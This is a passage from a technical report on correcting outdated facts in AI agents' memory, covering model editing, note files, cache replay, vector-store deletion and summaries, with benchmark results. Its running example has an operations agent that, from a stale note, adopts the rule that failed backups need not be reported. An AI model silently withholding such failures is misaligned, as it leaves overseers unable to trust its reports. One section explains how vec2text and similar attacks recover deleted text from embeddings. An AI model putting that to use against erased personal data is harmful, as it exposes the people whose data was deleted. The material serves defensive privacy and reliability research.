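All these methods assume that the agent's beliefs are separate sentences. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that AGM is harder to apply when beliefs are spread over stored memory, retrieved text, summaries and model weights. Researchers try to correct a belief in the weights with model editing, which changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody has adequately specified what the right result of such an edit would be.

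A new fact is often compatible with many states of the world. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. Denials are especially open-ended. A model that learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street has little basis for choosing another address. Similarly, "The nightly check is no longer suspended" leaves open whether the old job is running again or a new one has replaced it.

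The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes, since two people with different background beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues knew of no work on editing that had taken this into account. A typical edit also consists only of a prompt and the desired answer, without a source or supporting evidence, so nothing indicates whether the model should accept or doubt the claim.

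A more specific request solves only part of the problem, because an engineer can specify only the consequences she foresees, such as that the agent should start reporting failures again. If she could list every consequence, she would hardly need an edit that spreads to related beliefs.

Hase and colleagues built a setting in which the right answer is known. They generated sentences about an invented world, using names and relations from the database Wikidata, and trained a small language model on them. In this world, where people studied affects what work they are likely to do. A separate statistical model, fitted to the same sentences, calculated how probable each fact should be after an edit. The researchers then edited the language model, for example by changing where somebody had studied. The edited model gave the new fact correctly every time. But when the edit should also have changed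 the answer to a second question, such as the person's occupation, the model answered that question correctly only 1% of the time.

The experiment fixed the right answers in advance, so underspecification can't explain that failure. Hase and colleagues caution that a larger model might do better than theirs, which had only 83 million parameters.

Hase and colleagues report that Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad took a more drastic position in 2023, arguing that people shouldn't treat language models as editable stores of knowledge at all and suggesting alternatives such as updating the documents a model retrieves. Hase and colleagues disagree, because they think developers need to be able to control individual beliefs in a model. For something like the state of a backup check, which changes often and fits on one line, Pinter and Elhadad's advice is surely easier to follow. They recognised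 its main difficulty, which is that the corrected document may conflict with what the weights still contain. The engineer's new note would conflict in this way if the adapter had learned from the old logs to keep quiet.

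## Editing a text note, and what the running session has already read

The line "Nightly backup check: suspended." in the operations agent's notes is the easiest item in its memory to correct, because the engineer can open the text file and change it. Every session that starts after her edit will read the corrected line, but a session that is already running has read the old one and may have acted on it.

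### Editing the line

The engineer searches for "suspended", which finds the line in the notes. She then reads the file for paraphrases, such as "skip the overnight check for now". This is quick for the notes that load at startup, since Claude Code loads at most 200 lines of its index file. For the longer files that the index points to, she can ask a language model to list every line that implies the check is off.

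Exact search is also unreliable for names, because a server may be "db-01" in one note and "DB 01" in another. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, tested memory systems on 385 difficult requests to update or delete a fact. Systems that used no language model succeeded in at most 5% of the cases where one identifier appeared with different capitals, spaces or separators. When a language model chose what to change as each request arrived, overall success rose from about 70% to at least 93%, excluding requests to change only part of an entry. The same model had drafted 253 of the cases, which may have helped it, but the gain was larger on the 132 cases that people wrote.

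Next she edits the line, changing only the outdated part if the rest is still true. This is easy in a text editor but impossible in a memory system that can only add and delete whole entries. She should put the new text where the old text was, because if the index has grown past 200 lines, a correction added at the end never loads, while an outdated line near the top still does.

She also has to check the other files. In OpenClaw, the background process that maintains the long-term file draws on the agent's daily notes. If she corrects only the long-term file, that process could later copy the old fact back from a daily note.

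Finally, the agent has to reload the file. The program copied the notes into the context window when the session began, and editing the file doesn't change that copy. The running session can also undo her edit. Before condensing a long conversation, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important, and an agent that still has the old fact in its window might write it down again. So it is safer for her to end the session before editing the file, then reopen the file to check that the line hasn't returned.

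### The old value beside the new one

The engineer could instead leave the old line and write "The nightly backup check is running again" underneath. This preserves the history, but the model then reads two conflicting lines and has to work out which is current.

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, measured how well models do this. The FactConsolidation task in their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, gives the agent a long numbered list of facts in which later statements contradict earlier ones, along with an instruction that a higher number means a newer fact. Single-hop questions require one fact, such as the country where a tool originated. Multi-hop questions, such as where somebody's spouse died, require combining several.

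On lists of about 262,000 tokens, the best model in the main comparison, GPT-5-mini, correctly answered 78% of single-hop questions and 28% of multi-hop questions. The memory system Mem0 answered 18% and 2%. Much of the difficulty comes from the length of the list. With a 6,000-token list, o4-mini answered 100% of single-hop questions and 80% of multi-hop questions, but with a 32,000-token list it answered only 61% and 14%.

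Some of the low multi-hop scores come from flaws in the benchmark. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested a simple program that uses no language model. It keeps the last value given for each fact and looks up the answer, and it got 80.25% of the 800 questions right. For 67 of the questions it missed, the expected answer could be reached only through a statement that a later one had overwritten. For example, one list gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, but the answer key to one question still has New Delhi. An agent that forgets the old value as instructed gets such a question wrong. These 67 include about a third of the multi-hop questions on the longest list.

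The remaining errors are harder to excuse because the simple program solved the same questions. On these 642 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.7%, and 61 of its 98 errors came from the longest list. For 496 questions, an agent built on keyword search retrieved every statement that the program had used, but it answered only 262 of those questions correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't examine the models' reasoning, so they can't say how these errors arose.

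FactConsolidation is probably harder than correcting a note about backups. The newer statement in each pair is invented and contradicts a real fact, so the model's training favours the old value. But a model won't have learned in training whether one company's backup check is running, unless its developer trained it on the company's logs.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) tested removal directly on the shortest FactConsolidation lists. On 100 single-hop questions, both models tested did much better when the old value was dropped before they answered than when both values were left in. On multi-hop questions, dropping old values at first did worse than keeping everything. To decide which values were old, the system had to group statements about the same fact, and GPT-4o-mini found the two groups it needed for only 34 of 100 questions. It usually lumped different facts together, so keeping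 only the newest statement in a group presumably discarded facts that were still true. The researchers had refined their instructions on the same questions, so they don't treat the results as confirmation. An engineer who edits by hand is less likely to lump different facts together, because she knows which lines concern the backup check.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents defer too readily to what they remember, provides similar evidence. Mem0, running on the small model Qwen3-8B, answered 70% of questions correctly when it retrieved only factual evidence. Its accuracy was about 36% when it also retrieved a memory that conflicted with the evidence, and about 6% when it retrieved only the memory. These groups contain different questions, so the memory may not explain the whole difference. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy, even on questions that required choosing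 a current memory over an outdated one.

### Scoring the use of outdated memories

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this problem, because an answer may contain the right fact and an outdated one. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced a benchmark called Memora and a score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), that penalises outdated content. Each question comes with a list of current facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated facts that it must leave out. The score is

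$$\text{FAMA} = \max\big(0,\; \text{MPA} - \lambda\,(1 - \text{FAA})\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

MPA is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. $N_{\text{presence}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ are the numbers of required and outdated facts, respectively.

Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out two old ones, so that $\lambda$ is 2/5. An answer with all three current facts scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, if it also includes one old fact, and 0.6 if it includes both. FAMA is therefore quite lenient, since a status report could describe the backup check as both running and suspended and still score above 0.5.

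Even so, the penalties for outdated content were substantial. Uddin and colleagues simulated conversations with ten invented users over a week, a month and a quarter. Six memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, lost an average of 18.2 points out of 300 in the weekly version and 29.5 in the quarterly one. The longer conversations contained many more updates and deletions, so the systems had more chances to make mistakes. The researchers read 25 faulty recommendations and traced 16 to an outdated memory. In one, the agent recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

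The evidence favours keeping the old value out of the text the model normally reads. Deleting it would lose the dated record that a correction needs, but the engineer can keep that record elsewhere. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that archives the old entry and links it to its replacement, so ordinary searches return only the new one. With text files, she can rewrite the notes line as "Nightly backup check: running" and move the old line, with its dates, to a history file that the agent opens only for questions about the past. A single line such as "running since Thursday, after a suspension" might work just as well, but FactConsolidation doesn't test this, because nothing in its older statements marks them as old.

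### What users of commercial assistants can delete

Someone who uses a commercial assistant can't open its files and has to rely on the controls the company provides. The table shows what four assistants let users delete and what may remain afterwards.

| Assistant | What the user can delete | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A single saved memory, or a whole conversation | The conversation after deleting the memory, and the memory after deleting the conversation |
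| Copilot | A single saved memory, or a whole conversation | The conversation after deleting the memory |
| Gemini | A single prompt, or a whole conversation | Later replies that drew on the deleted prompt |
| Claude | A single memory, or all memories at once | Past conversations, which Claude can search |

ChatGPT keeps saved memories separate from chat history, so deleting a conversation doesn't delete any memory saved from it. OpenAI says that switching off the use of saved memories doesn't delete them either, and warns that a user may also have to delete every chat in which the information came up. This can mean losing the rest of each chat because, as Ohrimenko points out, a ChatGPT user can't delete one prompt without deleting the whole conversation.

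SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that, after a change in August 2026, users can view, edit and delete what Claude remembers topic by topic. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, they can also pause memory, which keeps everything stored but stops Claude from using it, or reset it, which permanently deletes everything. In this report's terms, pausing is suppression and resetting is deletion. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes searching old conversations as a separate feature, so deleting a memory presumably leaves the original conversation where Claude can find it.

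The details for Copilot and Gemini come from Ohrimenko, who tried the controls herself. A user told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Copilot used the chat history to bring back a deleted memory, as described earlier. A Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but Gemini's other replies still revealed the location. These single demonstrations can't show how often such failures happen.

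Old messages can also influence an assistant after it stops reading them. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model could read only the last five messages. The user's opening message about Paris soon fell outside that limit, but one of the model's replies had drawn on it. The model could still read that reply later and revealed the location again. An agent in the middle of a task passes information forward in the same way.

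### What a running session keeps

As an agent works, it writes replies and plans based on what it has read, and when the conversation grows long, the program replaces older messages with a summary. Yao and colleagues point out that deleting the stored note doesn't change these replies, plans or summaries.

The program also stores a key-value cache of the model's intermediate results. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, and uses those of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Saving them means the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. From the second layer on, a token's key and value also depend on the tokens before it. If the agent reads about the suspended check and then about disk space, the cached numbers for disk space partly depend on the suspended check.

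Cutting the note's own tokens out of the cache is therefore not enough. When Yao and colleagues tried this, agents still revealed the deleted item in 13 to 93% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks. The deletion also made the agents act less like an agent that had never received the item, because removing numbers from the middle of the cache damaged the rest of the session.

### Why the later steps must be replayed

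Yao and colleagues instead return the session to the point just before the item arrived and run it again without the item. In the notation introduced earlier, $R_t$ is the agent's real state after step $t$, $R_t^{-z}$ is its state in a history without the item $z$, and $z$ arrives at step $\tau$. Both histories start from the same state and contain the same observations until $\tau$, so

$$R_t = R_t^{-z} \quad \text{for all } t \le \tau - 1$$

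The program can keep this shared beginning by cropping the cache just before the item. This is safe because keys and values never depend on later tokens.

After that point, the agent's whole state may depend on the item. The agent may have ignored the note when it wrote a later plan, but to prove this, someone would have to trace which parts of the state influenced each word. Yao and colleagues assume that nobody can do this reliably. They therefore discard the original state from step $\tau$ on and run steps $\tau$ to $T$ again, where $T$ is the last step. The number of steps to replay is

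$$T - \tau + 1$$

They also prove that no exact method can use fewer in the worst case. A method can either look up a stored state or run the agent forward one step. If the item changed every later state, no stored state after step $\tau - 1$ belongs to the history without the item, so the method has to start from the last shared state and work forward one step at a time.

Suppose the operations agent has taken 40 steps and read the outdated note at step 31. The program can keep the first 30 steps and replay only the last 10, whereas restarting the session would mean running all 40 again. In the replay, the agent reads the notes without the outdated line at step 31 and bases its later plans and summaries on them.

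But a notes file that loads at startup enters the session at step 1, so the program has to replay all 40 steps. The program can skip steps only when the agent opens a file partway through a session or learns the fact from a later message.

The replay exactly reproduces the history the agent would have had without the item only if three conditions hold. The model must choose its words deterministically, or use the same random choices each time. The agent must receive the same observations it would have received in that history. And it must not have done anything outside the session after step $\tau$ that the program can't undo. To meet the last two conditions, Yao and colleagues reuse recorded tool results or run read-only tools again from a saved copy of the environment. They run tools with outside effects in a simulated copy, so that the agent doesn't, for example, send the same payment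 twice.

### How well the methods worked

Yao and colleagues adapted 280 episodes from three existing sets of agent tasks. The 100 from LongMemEval put a personal fact into the agent's memory. The 100 from ToolSandbox delivered an identifier in a tool's output, and the 80 from AgentDojo involved workplace messaging, office work, banking and travel. In each episode the agent used the item in an answer, and often in a summary or plan. The researchers then applied each forgetting method to identical copies of the session and gave the agent a new task. After deleting a home address, for example, they might ask it to book an appointment near the user's home.

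They also asked the agent six kinds of question, including a direct question, a request to list what it knew, and "what were you told to forget?". The earlier example of the revoked provider preference comes from a separate test of 30 episodes. The agent had to choose between that provider and a nearly identical one, with each pair shown in both orders.

The table gives the main results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of results lists the three task sets in the order above, and the last column shows their average.

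| Method | Revealed the item in a new task | Revealed it under any of six questions | Avoided the provider | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86%, 100%, 97% | 100% in every set | 100% | 36 |
| Delete the stored record | 86%, 100%, 97% | not reported | 100% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38%, 72%, 0% | 100% in every set | 100% | 55 |
| Remove only the original text | 84%, 94%, 39% | 73–97% | 80% | 200 |
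| Remove the exact words everywhere and rebuild | 0% in every set | not reported | 100% | 220 |
| Replay from before the item | 0% in every set | 0% in every set | 32% | 133 |
| Restart without the item | 0% in every set | 0% in every set | 32% | 1,235 |

Deleting the record made no difference because the agent continued from the same session, which still contained the item. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the model was also set to answer deterministically. The experiment's contribution is measuring how often agents went on to use an item that was still in the session. A fresh session would no longer load the deleted record, though it might load a summary or note the agent had written from it.

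An agent told to forget an item still revealed it in 87 to 100% of episodes when asked what it had been told to forget. The instruction looked effective on AgentDojo only because the new task didn't require the item.

The provider test detects influence that a word search would miss, because none of the agents ever stated the preference. Removing the exact words everywhere failed because the agent had paraphrased the preference in its own notes. When Yao and colleagues also removed the provider's name, avoidance fell to 35%, close to the 32% after a restart. An engineer could do the same with a server's name, but listing every way to say that a check is off would be harder.

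Deleting everything derived from the item, without replaying, stopped the agent from revealing it but also removed summaries and plans that the agent would have written anyway. The agent's actions then differed from those of an agent that had never received the item. Replay left no measurable difference. When the random choices in both runs were matched, the replayed agent's output was the same as the restarted agent's, token for token, in all 450 comparisons.

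Replay's advantage over simpler methods depends on whether one counts recomputed tokens or time. Many systems automatically reuse the cached beginning of a conversation, and a restart that did so recomputed only 202 tokens, compared with 133 for replay. But the restart still had to generate every later reply again, which takes most of the time. In sessions where none of the later work depended on the item, replay took about 3 to 4 seconds and a restart about 12, and reusing the cache hardly shortened the restart. Replay was faster because the program could feed those later replies back in as text. It could do so only because the experiment supplied a record of which replies were independent of the item, and the theory assumes that no such record is available.

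### Where replay stops working

Replay also stopped the leaks on the other two models Yao and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. All the models they tested had only seven or eight billion parameters. A larger model might follow an instruction to forget more faithfully, so the figure of 100% may not hold for the best current models. The sessions were also very short. A full restart recomputed an average of 1,235 tokens, while a working agent can read more than that in a single log file.

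The need for repeatable observations is a bigger obstacle in practice. A program can safely feed back a recorded disk-space reading, but it also has to feed back people's messages unchanged. Suppose the agent told the engineer at step 33 that it was ignoring a failed backup because the check was suspended, and she replied at step 34 that the check had resumed. In the replay, the agent never says this but still receives her recorded reply.

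Outside effects are even harder to handle. If a backup failed at step 35 and the agent didn't report it, the replayed agent may do so. But the program runs that report only in the simulated copy, which leaves the kind of false record described earlier. The engineer should therefore save a list of the failures the agent saw before she replays anything.

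## Finding every copy in a vector store

The engineer can read a notes file from top to bottom, but a vector store may hold thousands of entries, and she sees only the ones that a search returns. This makes it hard to find the identifiers of the entries she needs to delete. Once she has an identifier, deleting the entry is easy. OpenSearch's *Delete Agentic Memory API* describes a command that takes a memory's type and identifier and returns the result "deleted".

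Redis' *Memory Lifecycle Management* shows the usual procedure, which is to search for a topic, collect the identifiers of the results and delete them in batches. The example search returns at most 1,000 results, so a large store may need several rounds. Redis can also delete memories automatically based on their age, time since last use, type or the size of the store, but these rules don't consider whether a memory is true.

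A request to delete a fact can create another copy of it. In Redis's memory server, a language model extracts facts from conversations in the background, so it could store the fact again from a message like "forget that the nightly backup check is suspended". For this reason, Ohrimenko's system for deleting messages either doesn't save deletion requests or marks them so that the model never reads them.

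### Why one similarity threshold fails

Suppose the engineer searches the store for "the nightly backup check is suspended", and the store also indexes the agent's working rules. The similarity scores below are invented for illustration.

| Entry | Similarity to the query | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Ops has paused the overnight check on backups." | 0.91 | Delete |
| "Backup verification is not running at night." | 0.84 | Delete |
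| "Nightly backups go to the Frankfurt data centre." | 0.71 | Keep |
| "Backup check off; on-call handover moved to Thursday." | 0.52 | Rewrite |
| "failed backups need not be reported" | 0.38 | Delete |

If she deletes everything that scores 0.8 or more, she removes the two plain copies and misses the other two entries that need changing. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 removes the handover entry but also deletes the true entry about Frankfurt. She has to lower it to 0.38 to include the rule, and that deletes all five entries.

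Let $q$ be the query, $C$ the entries that need changing and $K$ the entries to keep. A threshold can separate them only if

$$\min_{e \in C} \cos(q, e) > \max_{e \in K} \cos(q, e)$$

Here the left side is 0.38 and the right side is 0.71. Leaving the rule out raises the left side only to 0.52.

The Frankfurt entry scores well because it concerns nightly backups. The handover entry scores worse because half of it is about something else, and a single embedding represents both halves. A second query, such as "backup check off", would probably raise that entry's score. It would help less in finding the rule, which mentions neither the check nor the suspension. She can find the rule more reliably by tracing what the agent derived from the original message.

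Even a perfect threshold could not correct the handover entry, because a threshold can only separate entries to delete from entries to keep. This entry has to be rewritten as "On-call handover moved to Thursday."

Ohrimenko measured the trade-off on 20 invented personas. Each persona told an assistant ten facts about itself and then asked it to delete one. The program compared the request with every earlier message, using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and deleted those that scored above a similarity threshold. The assistant then answered one question about the deleted fact and three about other facts. Before the deletion, it had answered all of them correctly.

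With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant still answered about 80% of the questions about deleted facts, and with 0.4 about half. At 0.2 this fell to 9%, but accuracy on the facts it should have kept fell to 86%. Matching Ohrimenko's own system, which traces replies back to the messages behind them, took a threshold of 0.1, and accuracy on the kept facts then dropped to 25.8%. (Ohrimenko writes that raising the threshold removes more of the unwanted facts. Her figures show the opposite, as one would expect, since fewer messages clear a higher bar.)

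At the 0.8 threshold, the remaining answers presumably came from the assistant's replies, because the request repeated the user's own statement and would have matched it almost perfectly. An acknowledgement can repeat a fact in words too different to meet the threshold.

A threshold that suits one store may not suit another. On conversations from a different dataset, the assistant still answered 40% of questions about the deleted facts correctly with a threshold of 0.8, and 18% with a threshold of 0.4. These figures are half or less of those for the personas. The assistant had answered only 84% of the questions correctly before deletion, but that accounts for less than half of the gap.

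Similarity is still useful for listing candidates. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user every message the system intends to remove, with the reason, and asking for confirmation. The engineer could search with a low threshold and several wordings, then decide about each result herself. She could review five candidates in a minute but would want help with 500.

### What a language model adds, and when

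Yang tested memory systems with the 385 requests that make up the harder part of a benchmark called ForgetEval. After each update or deletion, the benchmark runs one search. The system passes if the top ten results contain everything that should remain and nothing that should have been removed. A pass therefore applies only to that query, and the test doesn't cover what is left on disk.

The table compares four approaches. LETHE deletes entries using fixed word-matching rules. Letta finds entries by their embeddings alone. A-MEM uses a language model to tag each entry when the agent saves it. The last column shows LETHE with an added language model that decides what the system should change as each request arrives.

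| Kind of request | Fixed rules (LETHE) | Embeddings only (Letta) | Model at write time (A-MEM) | Model at deletion time (LETHE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identifier, written in different ways | 5% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| One name, in different scripts | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two identifiers that begin alike | 82% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| One entry that holds two facts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
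| A new fact worded unlike the old one | 82% | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| A series of dated changes | 100% | 57% | 100% | 100% |

Yang developed LETHE, which is a reason for some caution about the results, though they don't clearly favor it. With fixed rules, LETHE passed 63.4% of all requests, compared with 62.9% for the simple store that comes with the agent toolkit LangGraph, and the difference could easily be chance.

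Those two systems had a low success rate on disguised identifiers, but some other systems without a language model did well. Letta and OpenMemory, which both rely on embeddings, passed 100% and 97% of these cases, respectively. Their embeddings evidently place "db-01" and "DB 01" close together.

The same closeness causes trouble when two identifiers look alike but refer to different things. Letta and A-MEM failed every such case, presumably because they couldn't distinguish the right entry from its neighbour. Yang also tried a database command that deletes every entry containing a given string, which passed 28% of these cases. With this command, a request to delete transaction TXN-12345 also removed TXN-123456.

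Using a model at deletion time seems to add nothing here, but the scores are too low for both versions of LETHE. The scorer searches for the deleted identifier as a string of characters, so it counts a failure when that string appears inside a longer identifier that should remain. A language model reread LETHE's seven failures in this group and attributed all seven to this error, so the fixed rules may have handled every case correctly.

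The fourth row is the most relevant to the entry about the backup check and the handover. Systems that can only replace or delete whole entries are bound to fail such cases, so Yang uses these cases to test whether a system can edit part of an entry. The edit needs no special database feature. LangGraph's store can't change an entry in place, so the program deleted the old entry and added a new one with the text the model had worked out, which passed 85% of the cases. The engineer can do the same by hand, keeping the original date on the new entry.

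Using a language model to process new facts before storing them can make deletion harder. Yang also tested Mem0 with and without this step. With it, Mem0 passed every case of disguised identifiers, up from 47%. But its score on dated changes fell from 100% to 8%, because the model tended to link a new fact to the old one and keep both. Its overall score fell from 68.3% to 43.6%. Yang used DeepSeek-V3, but Mem0's developers had tuned their instructions for GPT-4o-mini, so Mem0 might do better with that model.

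The high scores from using a model at deletion time also depend on who wrote the test. Four people at another institute, who knew the categories but not Yang's hypothesis, wrote 77 usable cases. LETHE passed 45.5% of these and LangGraph's store with the added model passed 50.6%, compared with over 90% for both on the main set. Both still handled all eight disguised identifiers, but neither passed any of the eight cases in which one entry held two facts. For about two thirds of the cases that every main system failed, Yang blames flaws in the scoring or the requests, such as a request so broad that it covered entries its author wanted to keep.

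LETHE's performance also depends on the model it uses. It passed 91.7% of the main set with DeepSeek-V3 and 76.6% with Qwen-2.5-72B. Llama-3.1-70B gave answers in a format that the program couldn't read, so the system fell back on its fixed rules. With DeepSeek-V3, the extra step cost about 17 cents for all 385 cases and took roughly 2.3 seconds per case.

Combining the methods seems best. The engineer can use exact matching to find server names and ticket numbers, and embeddings to find paraphrases. A model or a person can then judge each candidate. She should repeat the searches afterwards with different wording.

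She can also make the next correction easier by storing one fact per entry. Ohrimenko considers splitting long messages into sentences, but warns that the pieces may still depend on one another. For example, "I live in Paris" and "I usually run next to river Seine" both reveal where the user lives, so the store still reveals it if she deletes only the first.

Some software merges similar memories automatically, which can undo a correction. By default, Redis's memory server looks every ten minutes for memories with a similarity of at least 0.95 and merges them. An operator can have it combine the texts, keep the newest or keep the oldest. The correction "The nightly backup check is suspended" might well score above 0.95 against the original "The nightly backup check is running". Keeping the oldest would discard the correction, and combining them would produce an entry with both values.

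### What the index leaves behind

A search can also miss a copy that would have scored well. Comparing a query with every entry is slow in a large store, so vector databases usually use an index to check only some entries. The most common kind, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each entry to several of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one entry, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the query, and continues until no neighbour is closer. This is fast, but the search can stop before reaching every close entry.

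Yang gives a sense of how often a search misses. On 500 questions about long conversations, LETHE's combination of word search and approximate vector search placed the right session among its first five results 93.8% of the time, and among its first ten 98.2% of the time. Some of these misses come from poor ranking and not from the index. Still, a question needs only one good result, while a correction needs every copy. If a search found each of three copies with a probability of 0.982, independently of the others, it would find all three with a probability of

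$$0.982^3 \approx 0.947$$

For a single correction, the engineer can skip the index and compare her query with every entry. With 100,000 entries of 1,536 numbers each, that takes about 150 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in under a second. This removes the misses caused by the index, but she still has to choose a threshold.

Deleting an entry is also complicated, because other entries are linked through it. *VectorMaton* (2026) describes a search method built on HNSW that avoids computationally intensive repairs to the graph by marking an entry as deleted and filtering it out of the results. The entry still takes up space, and searches may slow down slightly as deleted entries accumulate.

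Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, checked what three widely used systems leave on disk after deletion. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each and treated 500 as deleted. ChromaDB returned nothing when queried for the deleted entries, but its index file still contained all 500 vectors, practically unchanged. The HNSW index in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function, so an application can only hide entries. The evidence on Weaviate is indirect because its file format prevented the researchers from extracting vectors. They infer that the vectors remained because the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

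An entry marked as deleted can also affect searches that never return it. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared an index containing 50 such entries with one from which they had fully removed those entries, and 95% of the result sets differed. They placed their queries beside the deleted entries, where the effect should be greatest, so the results of ordinary queries probably change much less. Still, an agent with such an index doesn't strictly meet the counterfactual standard, because the deleted entry helps determine what else it retrieves.

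Rewriting an entry can leave a similar trace. Suppose the engineer changes the handover entry's text but the program keeps the old embedding, which still represents the deleted clause. The entry will still turn up in searches about the backup check and may rank too low in searches about the handover. LETHE avoids this by computing a new embedding whenever it edits an entry. In a system that doesn't, the engineer should delete the entry and add it again.

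### Recovering text from an embedding

When someone asks an operator to erase a home address, a leftover vector matters if an attacker can turn it back into text. A method called vec2text, published in 2023, does this with two models. The first guesses the text from its vector. The program then embeds the guess, and the second model uses the difference between the two vectors to improve the guess, usually over several rounds. In its best reported setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

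In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same method on newer commercial embeddings and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, slightly longer than the backup entries. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related requests, 24.5% of general requests, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces. The rates for Mistral's embeddings ranged from 7.0% to 31.6%.

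These figures are not an upper limit, since Elaasar and Lopes used one method, one training run and at most five rounds of correction. They didn't measure how much the method could guess without the embedding. Health questions often begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may explain part of the highest score. They also didn't count how often the method recovered names or numbers, which matter most in an erasure request.

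Chakraborttii and colleagues used a ready-made version of vec2text to recover names and places from vectors that users would believe deleted. From 98 biographies of living people, they recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. To rule out information from other entries, they looked at 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered at least one name or place from nine of them. On real intensive-care notes, the method recovered almost nothing until they trained it on medical text, and even then the reconstructions overlapped only modestly with the originals.

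According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every method it surveys for reconstructing text from vectors also requires either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Anyone can pay for access to a commercial model, and one recent method, Zero2Text, needs only that access and no training. To read entries that a database has marked as deleted, an attacker must also get the database files, for example as an employee or through a stolen backup.

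Adding random noise to embeddings is a common defence, but it makes searches less accurate. At the lowest noise level Chakraborttii and colleagues tried, vec2text's output was little better than generic text, but searches returned only 55.8% of the correct top ten results. Noise also may not keep working as a defence. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove the noise using only noisy embeddings, then reconstructs the text.

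An operator who has to erase an address should therefore rebuild the index from the remaining entries and then deal with older copies of the file. Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that a copy made before the rebuild still exposes as much data as before. They propose encrypting the deleted vectors and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced recovery to zero. This protects an old backup only if its vectors were already encrypted with that key. The key must also be unrecoverable, and an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, can leave it readable on the disk.

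## Summaries and rules derived from the deleted fact

Suppose the engineer has deleted her message about the suspended check and every copy her searches found. The agent still has two things it made from that message: a weekly summary that mentions the suspension, and the rule "failed backups need not be reported". Few memory systems would remove either. Ding and colleagues point out that forgetting usually changes one version of a record, while a summary written earlier can still contain the same fact.

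Derived entries can make up most of an agent's memory. In a test on long conversations, *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counted 967 memories that a language model had written from 2,795 turns of dialogue.

### What summaries keep

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a deleted item survives in a summary. The researchers planted strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in the users' messages of LongMemEval conversations and presented each as a private session token. There are about 5.6 billion possible strings, so an agent that repeated one had almost certainly read it in its memory. After deleting the strings, the researchers asked the agent for them directly, asked what it remembered about the user, and gave it fake debugging commands.

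The table shows the five ways of deleting the strings. The results are for Gemma 3 12B with a memory that summarised each session as a list of key facts.

| Deletion mode | Raw messages | Summaries | Strings still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| Raw only | String removed | Unchanged | 21% |
| Re-summarise | String removed | Written again from the cleaned messages | 0% |
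| Full purge | String removed | String removed | 0% |
| Tombstone | Marker in place of the string | Marker in place of the string | 0% |

Deleting only the raw messages achieved nothing here, because the strings that had reached the summaries stayed there. Most strings had never reached the summaries, since an agent that stored whole messages revealed 79% of them before any deletion. The result was similar for GPT-4o-mini, with 22% of strings recoverable after raw-only deletion. The deletion test covered only 50 cases, but a drop from about a fifth to zero is unlikely to be chance.

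For ordinary facts, the problem is probably worse than these figures show. Chen and colleagues counted a leak only when the agent repeated the exact string, and they acknowledge that this test can't detect a paraphrase. A summary is also more likely to include an ordinary fact than a random code. When Gemma's memory held one-sentence summaries instead of whole messages, its recall of details that require exact wording fell from about 40% to 32%, while its recall of facts that can be reworded hardly changed.

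Full purge and tombstone, two of the three successful modes, have the same difficulty. They search the summaries for the string, so they would miss a clause like "ops has paused the overnight check". Re-summarising avoids this because the program only has to find the fact in the raw messages.

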